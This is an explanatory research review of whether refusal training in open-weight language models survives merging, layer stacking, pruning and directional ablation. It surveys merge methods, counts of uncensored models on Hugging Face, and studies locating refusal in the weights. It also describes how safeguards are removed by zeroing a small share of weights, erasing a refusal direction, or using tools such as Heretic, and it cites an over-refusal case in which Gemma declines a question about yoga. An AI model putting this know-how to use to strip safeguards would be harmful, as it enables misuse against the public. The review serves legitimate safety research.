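# Does safety survive when open-weight language models are merged, stacked, pruned or edited without training?

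## What are gradient-free weight edits, and how is a model's safety measured?

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight language model, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training. The usual way to change a model's behaviour is to train it further by gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some examples, calculates how that error would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A gradient-free weight edit changes a model's weights, or the order of its layers, without gradient descent on those weights. Such edits include averaging two models into one, interleaving the layers of two models, running some layers twice, deleting layers, and overwriting chosen weights with calculated values.

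Arcee's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit for combining models, can run a merge entirely on an ordinary processor, or with as little as 8 GB of graphics memory. It reads and writes weight files, so according to *LLMTailor* (2026) it needs neither retraining nor backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. The process doesn't test whether the edited model still refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with a poisoning.

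### Layers and the running signal

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) ran most of its tests on Meta's Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers of 202 million weights each. The layers all have the same shape and differ only in the values of their weights.

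A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

h_new = h_old + f(h_old)

Here h is the token's vector and f is what the layer computes from it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that early layers write to and later layers read from.

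By this formula, the final vector in Llama 2 7B is the starting vector plus 32 updates, one per layer. Removing layer 15 removes one term from the sum, so layer 16 receives a vector slightly different from the one it received in training, but of the same kind. In a network without the addition, each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so deleting a layer gives the next one input in an unfamiliar format. Earlier work found that image networks with the addition tolerated deletions, while those without it did not. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion test on transformers and found that removing any layer except the first barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

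Sun and colleagues compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, who each add a few strokes to a canvas or pass it on. Losing one painter or swapping two makes the result worse, but it is still a picture. In their tests, skipping or reordering middle layers reduced performance gradually, while the first and last few layers were less tolerant of such changes. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found much the same in smaller models. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining, and the altered models kept 72–95% of the original's prediction accuracy, though changing the first layer was catastrophic. They hypothesise that the residual connections let training build many shallow sub-networks side by side, so that no single path is essential.

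The middle layers seem to share a format while doing different work. When Sun and colleagues replaced a run of middle layers with copies of the centre one, performance fell to chance level faster than under any other change they tried, including skipping the layers. Some pruning methods decide what to cut by checking whether neighbouring layers have similar vectors, but this similarity is weak evidence that a layer is unnecessary. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a score for how many distinguishable states the stream passes through. They prove that a model of L layers whose updates are equally large and entirely unrelated would score only 2L/(L+1), which is 1.94 for 32 layers. By layer 20 the stream already contains twenty updates, so one more barely changes its direction, however useful that update may be.

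These experiments measured general ability through next-token prediction, commonsense questions and school mathematics, but none measured refusal. The damage was also uneven, with mathematics and abstract reasoning declining fastest in the tests by Sun and colleagues. A good benchmark average is therefore weak evidence about any behaviour the benchmarks leave out.

### How refusal gets into the weights

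Developers make a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been specifically trained to refuse requests. Post-training then tunes the base model on conversations and human preferences. According to *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024), models typically learn to refuse at this stage, through fine-tuning on unsafe prompts paired with replies such as "I am sorry, but I cannot help".

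Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly. In *Language Models are Super Mario*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) subtracted the weights of base models from those of their fine-tuned versions and found that individual weights had usually changed by no more than 0.002. They took the small size and redundancy of these changes as a sign that fine-tuning mainly unlocks abilities the model gained in pretraining. They studied instruction-following, mathematics and code, so extending this to refusal is a guess, though a natural one. The base model would hold the knowledge, and the small changes from fine-tuning would hold the habit of withholding some of it.

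### Task vectors and merging

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave that difference a name. A task vector is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of the model it was tuned from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

The symbol θ stands for all of a model's weights in a fixed order, so τ has one entry per weight. Weight merging combines models of the same architecture position by position, and most of its methods are variations on one formula:

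θ_merged = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Each coefficient λ scales its task vector. With a single vector and λ = 1, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ subtracts a behaviour; Ilharco and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text.

"Base" in this formula need not mean the raw pretrained model, and for safety the choice matters. Hammoud and colleagues set already-tuned chat models, Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Instruct, as θ_base. Suppose that a chat model and a mathematics model both descend from the same raw model, that r is the chat model's task vector (refusal training included), and that m is the mathematics model's. Measured from the chat model, the mathematics model's task vector is m − r. Add λ times this to the chat model and the result is

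θ_raw + (1 − λ)r + λm

At λ = 0.5, the weights keep only half of the refusal training. If changes are measured from the raw model instead, r and m have separate coefficients, and setting both to 1 adds m while keeping all of r. A model's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, so experiments are needed to find out whether half of r produces half the refusals, all of them or none.

Linear averaging, the simplest merge, multiplies each model's weights by a share, with the shares summing to 1, and adds the results. This is the formula above with the shares as coefficients. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that averaging works only among models descended from the same base, because a network's hidden units have no natural order. If the units are shuffled and their connecting weights are shuffled to match, the network computes the same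 thing. Two networks trained from separate random starts will hold similar features in different places, so averaging them position by position mixes unrelated features. Descendants of one base model keep its order. Their weights also stay close together, which limits the harm from averaging. For two well-trained models, the loss at the midpoint exceeds the mean of the two losses by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L bounds how sharply the loss surface curves. This bound covers only the loss the experimenter measures, so a low loss on medical questions does not guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests.

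SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, merges two models along an arc instead of a straight line. One treats each model's weights (in practice, each layer's weights) as a vector, computes the angle Ω between the two, and takes

[sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_A + [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_B

where α runs from 0 (all A) to 1 (all B). The motive is that straight averaging shortens vectors which point in different directions. The midpoint of two vectors of length 1 at right angles has length 0.71, while the SLERP midpoint has length 1. Song and Zheng write that SLERP keeps the magnitude constant, which is true only if the two vectors start out equally long. For close relatives the whole matter is nearly moot, because as Ω shrinks the two multipliers approach 1 − α and α, and SLERP turns into plain averaging. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2024), in *Arcee's MergeKit*, merged a medical model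 with Llama 2 7B's chat version both ways, and the two results scored within half a point of each other on all six benchmarks.

TIES starts from two complaints about averaging, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, set out. Most entries of a task vector hardly matter, yet in an average they dilute the entries of other vectors that do. And two vectors may push the same weight in opposite directions, so that the average serves neither. TIES answers with three steps:

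1. Trim. Within each task vector separately, keep the largest entries by absolute size and set the rest to zero. The standard recipe keeps the top 20%, which in tests on eleven tasks performed about as well as keeping everything.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the surviving entries across all the vectors and take the sign of the sum.
3. Merge. Average only the surviving entries that have the elected sign, leaving zeros out of the count. Multiply by λ and add the result to the base.

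Song and Zheng call the election a majority vote, which is misleading. The result depends on the size of the entries rather than their number, so a single entry of +0.5 outweighs two of −0.1.

DARE, from Yu and colleagues, sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected contribution to each layer's output stays the same. At p = 0.9, it removes about nine entries in ten and makes the rest ten times larger. The fine-tuned models they tested lost little performance at that rate, and some tolerated 99%. Without the rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% of entries noticeably hurt performance. DARE also fails when the weight changes are large, as after continued pretraining, where they can reach about 0.03 per weight. It only prepares the task vectors, and a second method, often TIES, then combines them.

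### A small example

This example uses a model with five weights and two task vectors, with entries given in thousandths. R comes from refusal training, and M comes from mathematics training and has nearly seven times the magnitude. Averaging gives each vector a coefficient of 0.5. The TIES merge keeps the top 40% of each vector, which is the two largest entries by magnitude, and uses λ = 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
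|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (refusal) | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| M (mathematics) | −2.0 | +0.5 | +3.0 | +0.4 | −1.0 |
| Average | −0.8 | +0.1 | +1.55 | +0.3 | −0.55 |
| R after trimming | +0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M after trimming | −2.0 | 0 | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| TIES merge | −2.0 | −0.3 | +3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging keeps half of every entry of R, even the smallest, but it also adds half of M. Refusal training had lowered weight 2 by 0.3, but M's half outweighs R's there, so the merged model has that weight raised by 0.1.

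TIES first trims R's three smallest entries, which make up 0.4 of its total absolute size of 1.1. The sign election then discards R's largest entry, on weight 1, because M's entry there is larger and has the opposite sign. Only R's entry on weight 2 remains, at full strength because trimming removed M's entry there. TIES trims each vector separately. With one cutoff for both, the four largest entries would all be M's and nothing of R would remain. DARE at p = 0.6 would keep each entry of R with a 40% chance and multiply kept entries by 2.5, so a draw that kept weights 2 and 4 would give −0.75 and +0.5.

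The numbers are invented, so they can't show which method better preserves refusal in a real model. That depends on whether refusal comes from a few large weight changes or many small ones, and on how often those changes conflict with the other models' changes.

### Edits to the stack, and a few others

A layer-stacked merge, which hobbyists call a frankenmerge, places whole layers from one or more models in a new sequence without changing their weights. In mergekit the method is called "passthrough" because it copies the weights unchanged. The merged model can have more layers than any of its parents. Goddard and colleagues give Goliath-120b as a popular example.

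Layer duplication is a layer-stacked merge in which a model's own layers appear more than once. For example, running layers 1 to 20 of a 32-layer model and then layers 11 to 32 gives a 42-layer model in which layers 11 to 20 run twice. The centre-layer test described earlier differs because it overwrote layers with copies, losing the originals. In the one model that *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) examined, the effect of duplication depended on where the repeated block sat. Accuracy collapsed when the block straddled layer 6, while repeating a well-chosen middle block gave a small gain.

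Depth pruning deletes whole layers, usually to make a model smaller and faster. Weight pruning keeps every layer but sets individual weights to zero, and quantisation rounds all the weights to fewer digits. Directional ablation, also known as abliteration, is the only one of these edits that targets refusal. It alters weights so that the model can no longer use its refusal direction, a direction in its internal activations that strongly affects whether it refuses.

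### Where the boundary lies

Some methods search automatically for good merging coefficients. In the evolutionary version, which Hammoud and colleagues adapt, a program draws many sets of coefficients at random, builds a merged model from each, scores the models on test questions, and draws the next round of coefficients close to the best. The search can look a lot like training because it uses data and a good deal of computing, but it counts as gradient-free because it never computes a gradient. It also adjusts only a handful of coefficients, while training adjusts billions of weights.

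Healing, a short training run meant to repair the damage from an edit, is not gradient-free, and it can itself change a model's refusal behaviour. Many published models combine a gradient-free edit with healing. For example, SOLAR-10.7B began as a layer-stacked merge, but its developers then trained it further, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what stacking alone does.

A few methods use gradients but still fit the definition, because they don't change any weight by gradient descent. Some pruning techniques compute gradients once to estimate how much each weight matters, then delete the weights with low scores. Fisher merging uses gradients to decide how much each model's value for a weight should count. Both approaches need data and use more memory than simple averaging.

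### Measuring refusal, and what refusal leaves out

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. A model can score 100% by refusing everything, so researchers also measure over-refusal, which is how often it refuses harmless requests. They often test this with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a stuck computer process. An edit that raises both rates makes the model refuse more in general, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

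Researchers identify refusals by phrase matching or with a judge model. Phrase matching searches each reply for stock wording like "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it counts as a refusal a reply that apologises and then supplies the instructions, and it misses refusals in unusual words. A judge model is a second language model that reads the request and the reply and classifies them. Hammoud and colleagues used LLaMA-Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to pick out refusals. Judge models handle odd phrasing better but also make errors. Refusal rates from two studies with different judges or question sets are not strictly comparable.

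Safety is harder to measure in edited models because the edit may have broken them. A model that has lost too many layers may answer a request for bomb-making instructions with gibberish. Phrase matching finds no apology in the reply and records a failure to refuse, even though the reply would help nobody. Careful studies therefore also use a judge to rate how harmful the answers are, based on whether they are specific and correct enough to be useful, and test the model's general ability.

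The reverse mistake is to take a broken model for a safe one. Ilharco and colleagues measured how often GPT-2 Large wrote toxic text and, as a control, its perplexity on Wikipedia articles. The original model wrote toxic text 4.8% of the time and had a perplexity of 16.4. One of their comparison methods, training in reverse on toxic examples, reduced toxicity to 0.0% but raised perplexity above ten billion. Subtracting a toxic task vector reduced toxicity to 0.8%, with a perplexity of 16.9.

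Refusal is also distinct from dangerous knowledge, so refusal tests don't measure how much of that knowledge a model has. A model may refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen even though it could do so correctly, or it may comply and get the steps wrong. To measure that knowledge, evaluators need questions the model will answer, such as multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology or chemistry.

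An edit can change a model's refusals without changing its knowledge, or the reverse. Cancelling the small change that post-training made to the weights could remove refusal but leave the base model's knowledge in place, which is the case that worries people most. Depth pruning may do the opposite. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruned models got worse at factual questions and retraining did not restore the facts. Such a model might still refuse to give instructions that it could no longer give correctly.

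## Who makes edited models, and how many are there?

The people who merge models are mostly hobbyists and small firms. They build on other people's models, which they find on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025, and *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) put the total at 2.9 million repositories by July 2026. A repository is one upload, so the same weights can appear in several.

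A merge starts with a recipe, a short text file that lists the parent models, the merging method and its coefficients. Mergekit then builds the new model from the recipe. Goddard and colleagues designed it for users who can't program, and they also host a web version. The user uploads a recipe or picks a ready-made one, names the new model and clicks "Merge", and the tool uploads the result directly to Hugging Face. Users can therefore publish a model without ever prompting it. An automated account posted one such upload, *mergekit-slerp-eundxnq*, which takes up 16.1 GB, including a 433-byte recipe and a description of about a kilobyte.

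By early 2024, people had made thousands of models with mergekit. People have also publicly released layer-stacked models such as Goliath-120B and RYS-XLarge.

Other users then quantise the new model, rounding its weights so it fits on an ordinary computer, and post the smaller copy under their own names. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 17% to 39%. These figures cover image and speech models as well as language models.

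### Why people merge

Merging is attractive mainly because it is cheap: it reuses training that somebody else paid for. Fine-tuning takes hardware and data, and Goddard and colleagues note that most teams can't get the human preference data they would need to align a model themselves. The researchers averaged a medical model with a chat model, and the result scored 48.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 33.1 for the medical model and 46.4 for the chat model. It also narrowly beat both on US medical licensing questions.

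That result was lucky, since the TIES and DARE merges of the same two models both scored below the chat model on MMLU. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that merging is not uniformly reliable, and warns that combining models of unknown provenance can amplify unwanted behaviour. But a failed merge takes only an hour or so, and its maker can try again with other coefficients.

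The Open LLM Leaderboard was Hugging Face's public ranking of models by benchmark results. It ran from 2023 to 2025, according to Klu's *Model merging*, and Song and Zheng report that merged models reached its top ranks. In *Add merge tag*, a user named ThiloteE asked the maker of an unlabelled merge to label it as one, saying that models like it were "degrading the leaderboard" for people who wanted to filter merges out.

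Many others merge models for fiction and role-play. They want a particular voice and regard refusals as a nuisance, so they may count a drop in refusals as an improvement. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) catalogued models that lack working safeguards, including 3,446 advertised for sexual or other adult role-play and 2,369 for adult storytelling. They describe one role-play and storytelling model that its maker built from six parents in three successive merges. Two of the six were already "uncensored", the community's word for models that don't refuse.

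### What a model card tells a downloader

A model card is the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 67% of 1.86 million models had cards. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the roughly 1.5 million models in an earlier snapshot had no card. The two teams probably counted differently, because otherwise the site would have had to gain about half a million cards while adding fewer than 400,000 models.

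Laufer and colleagues found that nearly all models with a recorded parent had a model card, but the parent's card was on average about twice as long as the child's.

Hugging Face has a field where uploaders can name a model's base model. The field is optional and nobody verifies it, and fewer than 30% of models name a parent, according to Horwitz and colleagues. Merges can be better documented, because some makers upload the mergekit recipe, which lists every parent and its share. There is no equivalent record for safety, so a model card can correctly name a parent that refused 95% of harmful requests without showing whether the child still does.

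Where the card is silent, the weights themselves can often settle the question of ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads a small sample of a model's weights, always at the same positions, and compares it with samples from candidate parents. Since a merged weight is roughly a weighted sum of the parents' weights, the tool can solve for the shares:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + αₙxₙ

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is the sample from one parent, and each α is that parent's share. Solving this directly gives noise, because the weights of related models are almost identical (cosine similarity of 0.99 or more) and many combinations fit equally well. The tool therefore requires the shares to sum to 1, which lets it subtract the base model from both sides. This leaves only the task vectors, which point in nearly unrelated directions when they come from separate training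 runs. On a DARE-TIES merge with a published recipe, the recovered shares came within 0.011 of the true ones. The tool rejects layer-stacked merges, whose layers no longer line up with their parents'.

### How common merges are

Nobody has a good figure for what share of derived models are merges. Laufer and colleagues write only that merges are "considerably more rare" than fine-tunes, quantised copies and adapters (small add-ons of trained weights). They could count only the relationships between models that uploaders had logged.

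Longpre and colleagues do give percentages, weighted by downloads. Merged models made up 3.8% of downloads in 2023, 1.4% in 2024 and 1.3% in 2025. For language models these are probably underestimates, for three reasons:

- Text generators made up only about a fifth of all downloads in 2025. If every merge were a text generator, merges would be about 6% of that group.
- The percentages come from 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in some week. A merge with a few thousand devoted users would not appear.
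- The annotators recorded only the last step in a model's history, so a quantised copy of a merge should count as quantised and not as merged.

The last of these could matter a lot, given how many people download the compressed copy and never touch the original.

Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by the downloads of their descendants, though they caution that this doesn't show that merging is the cause.

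*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) collected 109,211 models and traced 90.1% of them to just 161 root models. The longest chain of descent had 40 steps. Anyone who downloads the last model in such a chain is relying on all 40 steps to have preserved any refusal training the root model's developer put in.

### Counting models with their safeguards removed

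The most detailed count of deliberately altered models is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched Hugging Face for 43 terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 more that do so only in context, with Chinese and Japanese equivalents, and went through everything that 15 known producers had published. This gave 17,727 candidate repositories. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted each into one of five categories, and rejected 30% as false positives. The remaining 12,360 consisted of

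- 3,471 original uncensored models, whose makers had intentionally altered the safety behaviour;
- 8,164 compressed copies of such models;
- 547 merges;
- 178 datasets for training safeguards away.

Some makers produced their originals with directional ablation, a gradient-free edit, but others fine-tuned the model on data with the refusals removed. The metadata for 21% of originals gave no indication of the method.

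Lin and colleagues had earlier found similar totals using a different method, described below. Their data run to July 2025 and include models from before 2024.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates examined | 17,727 | 17,104 |
| Counted as uncensored | 12,360 | 11,598 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 |
| Merges | 547 | 744 |

The two counts agree less closely than they appear to, because they use different definitions. Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral-7B-v0.1, with nearly 20 million downloads. Still, in both counts about two-thirds to three-quarters of the repositories are compressed copies, and only around one in twenty is a merge. Of the 744 merges Lin and colleagues found, 538 were credited to mergekit.

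Production rose after Heretic, a tool that automates directional ablation, came into use in November 2025. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

10a Labs attributes 54% of the originals from early 2026 to Heretic. If that share held for the whole period, Heretic would account for about 180 models a month. The other 155 or so would still be well above the old average of 89, though some of them may be Heretic models that their makers didn't label. Growth may also have started before November, which the old average wouldn't show. So automation seems to explain most of the increase, but perhaps not all of it.

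The census has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. No human checked the classifier's decisions against a labelled sample, so its error rate is unknown. The census counts repositories rather than distinct sets of weights. It also omits private repositories and other hosting sites, including the Chinese platform ModelScope.

### Why deleting a model rarely removes it

Each original has an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, but the number varies a good deal. One producer's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9.

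Producers and repackagers of uncensored models are largely different people, since only 24% of producers also redistribute. Production is scattered, and 61% of producers have published only one uncensored model. Repackaging is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest of them takes public requests. The third largest runs a service that converted more than 26,000 models in all, and uncensored models were incidental to it, so some uncensored models spread without the repackager having any particular interest in them.

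*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found that downloads were also concentrated, with the top 5% of providers accounting for over 60% of them. More than half of the models came in a format meant for consumer hardware.

Taking down a model does little once copies exist under other names. The second-largest repackaging account, which hosted 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the census closed. 10a Labs reports that copies of its models remain elsewhere, but doesn't say how many. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified had spread from Hugging Face to five other platforms. Users can also get models through Ollama, a program and model library that lets them download and run a model with a single command. Among 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, 43% mentioned Ollama in their instructions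 and 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face.

Companies use the same channels. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored version of a Mistral model from a well-known producer, and volunteers later made 73 repackaged copies.

### The models nobody advertises

A keyword search finds models whose makers advertise the lack of refusals. But someone might average a chat model with a mathematics model, check the mathematics scores and publish the result without knowing that it has lost its refusals. Its model card would contain none of the 55 search terms. 10a Labs' definition would exclude such a model anyway, because it covers only intentional removal. The 547 merges in its census therefore don't show how many merges have lost refusal by accident.

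Lin and colleagues tested keyword search on a set of models with known status, half censored and half uncensored. Searching the metadata for telltale terms classified 74% correctly. Their own method, which links each model to its parents and training datasets and uses a neural network to infer its status from these relatives, classified 99% correctly. They give the example of Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9, which can be identified as uncensored even if its model card doesn't say so, because it descends from a base model without safeguards and three datasets from which someone had removed the refusals.

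A model's family connections are less help in finding accidental losses of safety. If two parents both refuse harmful requests, this method would probably label their merge as safe, but that is what needs testing. The team tested only twelve uncensored merges that the method had already flagged. Given 55 harmful prompts, these merges answered 66% without a stock refusal phrase, against 62% for their parents. In one case, parents that answered 85% and 47% produced a merge that answered 58%.

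Testing every model is impractical. Lin and colleagues estimate that each one takes at least ten minutes to install, so installing the 700,000 they cite on Hugging Face in mid-2024 would take at least 13 years on one machine, before any testing. Installing a random sample of 300 merges would take about two days at that rate, but none of these studies drew one.

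## Where in the weights does refusal sit?

Knowing where refusal sits in the weights would help to predict which edits damage it, whether they delete layers, repeat them or average the weights of several models. If the weights behind refusal are all in four layers of a 32-layer model, deleting those four stops the model refusing altogether. If they are spread evenly across the network, deleting any four layers should weaken refusal about as much as it weakens the model's other abilities.

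Researchers look for where refusal sits in the weights in two ways. Some remove part of a model that refuses and check whether it still refuses, which shows whether that part is necessary. Others put part of a refusing model into one that complies and check whether it starts refusing, which shows whether that part is sufficient. The results can differ if a model has two mechanisms that can each trigger a refusal, because removing only one leaves the other working.

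### Early evidence for a small target

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran the removal test on the 7B and 13B chat versions of Llama 2. They scored each weight separately for how much it mattered to refusing harmful requests and to following ordinary instructions, then zeroed weights that mattered to refusal but not to ordinary instructions. Zeroing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 0 to over 90%. They also split each weight matrix into a sum of simple components, called ranks. Removing fewer than 100 of 4,096 ranks, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect.

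The edits did mild damage to the model's other abilities, though the raw scores may understate it. The team accepted edits that kept average accuracy on six benchmarks above 0.5, compared with 0.58 for the original model. Three benchmarks offer two answers per question and three offer four, so guessing would score about 0.375. A model that fell from 0.58 to 0.50 would therefore lose nearly two-fifths of its margin over guessing. Some rank edits kept accuracy higher. After one of them, the model still scored 0.58 but answered 71% of harmful requests in ordinary use.

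The 3% figure also depends on leaving out the weights that ordinary tasks need. When the researchers removed the weights with the highest safety scores regardless of their other uses, accuracy fell to about 0.35, which is no better than guessing. Removing only the most safety-relevant rank lowered it to 0.38. Much of what refusal depends on therefore also serves ordinary tasks. This is plausible because a model has to understand a request before it can decline it. The overlap between safety and ordinary tasks was smaller in the feed-forward parts of the layers (multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs) than in the attention parts.

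Refusal can also fail when the critical weights don't change. Wei and colleagues froze the most safety-relevant 48% of weights and fine-tuned the rest on 50 harmless examples. The model then answered 91% of harmful requests, the same as with nothing frozen. Freezing helped only when they trained on just ten examples. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. Whether a merge could do the same is unknown, so a merge can't be assumed safe just because it leaves these weights unchanged.

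A few months later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, traced refusal to something even more compact, a single vector. They studied 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and recorded their activations, the vectors that pass through the residual stream. In each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, and called the result the refusal direction. Erasing it from the stream largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might strain the body.

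Every layer can write to the residual stream, so even a single refusal direction may come from dozens of layers, each contributing a little. Abliteration blocks the direction by changing weights throughout the network, whereas deleting one layer removes only that layer's contribution.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) proposed that refusal sits in a short run of consecutive layers in the middle of the model. Its evidence is a layer-by-layer comparison of activations. In the early layers, the activations for a harmful request and a normal one are about as similar as those for two normal requests. From the middle layers on, the harmful request's activations are clearly different. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same pattern, with the gap appearing in the middle layers and then levelling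 off.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated this work in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* and found the gap consistently across ten datasets. They could not reproduce the second step, which narrows the range by scaling layers up or down and watching for over-refusal, and they did not get one consistent set of layers from three datasets.

The gap is weak evidence of where refusal sits. It shows where a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the weights that turn this distinction into a refusal may be elsewhere. Wei and colleagues found that over half of Llama 2 7B's attention heads could separate harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy. But removing the heads that did this best was less effective at stopping refusals than removing the weights their own method picked out.

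### Moving refusal from one model to another

In the most direct test of location so far, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (*Localizing Safety Alignment*, August 2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into an otherwise identical model without the safety training. This is a merge in which the safety-trained model's coefficient is 1 for the selected weights and 0 for the rest.

The researchers used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the aligned model is RealSafe-R1-7B, which its developers made by training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on about 15,000 safety examples. Both have 28 layers. In the Llama pair, the aligned model is saferlhf_ultra_sft and its partner is Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers each. The Llama comparison may not isolate safety training as well, because the researchers describe the aligned model as a fine-tune of Llama's instruct version. If its partner was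 the raw pretrained model, the copied weights also carry the effects of ordinary instruction training.

The researchers kept up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks, choosing ones that the aligned model refused and its partner answered. A transplant would score 30 if it carried over all the refusal behaviour and should score close to 0 if it carried over none. The researchers read all the replies themselves instead of relying on phrase matching. They later repeated the test for the Qwen pair on 100 new prompts chosen in the same way.

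| Weights copied from the aligned model | Qwen: TwinPrompt | Qwen: SGXSTest | Qwen: AdvBench | Qwen: new set (of 100) | Llama: TwinPrompt | Llama: SGXSTest | Llama: AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First half | 8 | 11 | 10 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
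| Second half | 9 | 11 | 18 | 44 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All attention weights | 5 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLP weights | 19 | 17 | 27 | 61 | 21 | 4 | 17 |

In the Qwen pair, transplanting MLP weights restored 17 to 27 of 30 refusals, while transplanting attention weights restored 2 to 10. The MLP transplant restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals in every comparison. Zong and colleagues conclude that refusal transfers mainly through the MLPs.

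That is true of the totals, but there are many more MLP weights to copy. By the models' published dimensions, MLP weights outnumber attention weights by about seven to one in the Qwen models and four to one in the Llama models. A fairer comparison is possible for the Qwen pair, because the MLP weights of four layers number about 0.8 billion, roughly the same as all the attention weights together. When the researchers copied the MLP weights four layers at a time, each block restored between 4 and 13 of the 100 new refusals, while copying the attention weights restored 8. So this experiment gives little reason to think that MLPs hold more refusal per weight than attention does.

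The layer-range results are hard to fit to any simple account of where refusal sits. No run of five layers restored more than 11 of 30 refusals, and in the Llama pair such runs restored almost nothing. Halves of the model restored more, but the more effective half differed between the pairs. In the Llama pair, the first half accounted for nearly all the restored refusals. In the Qwen pair, the second half did as well or better, restoring 44 of the 100 new refusals against 24 for the first half.

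Zong and colleagues ran a greedy search over the four-layer MLP blocks. They started from the unaligned model and at each step copied in the block that restored the most refusals, until they had copied every block. They broke ties by counting other harmless replies. In all six searches, one for each pair and benchmark, the first block chosen covered layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0).

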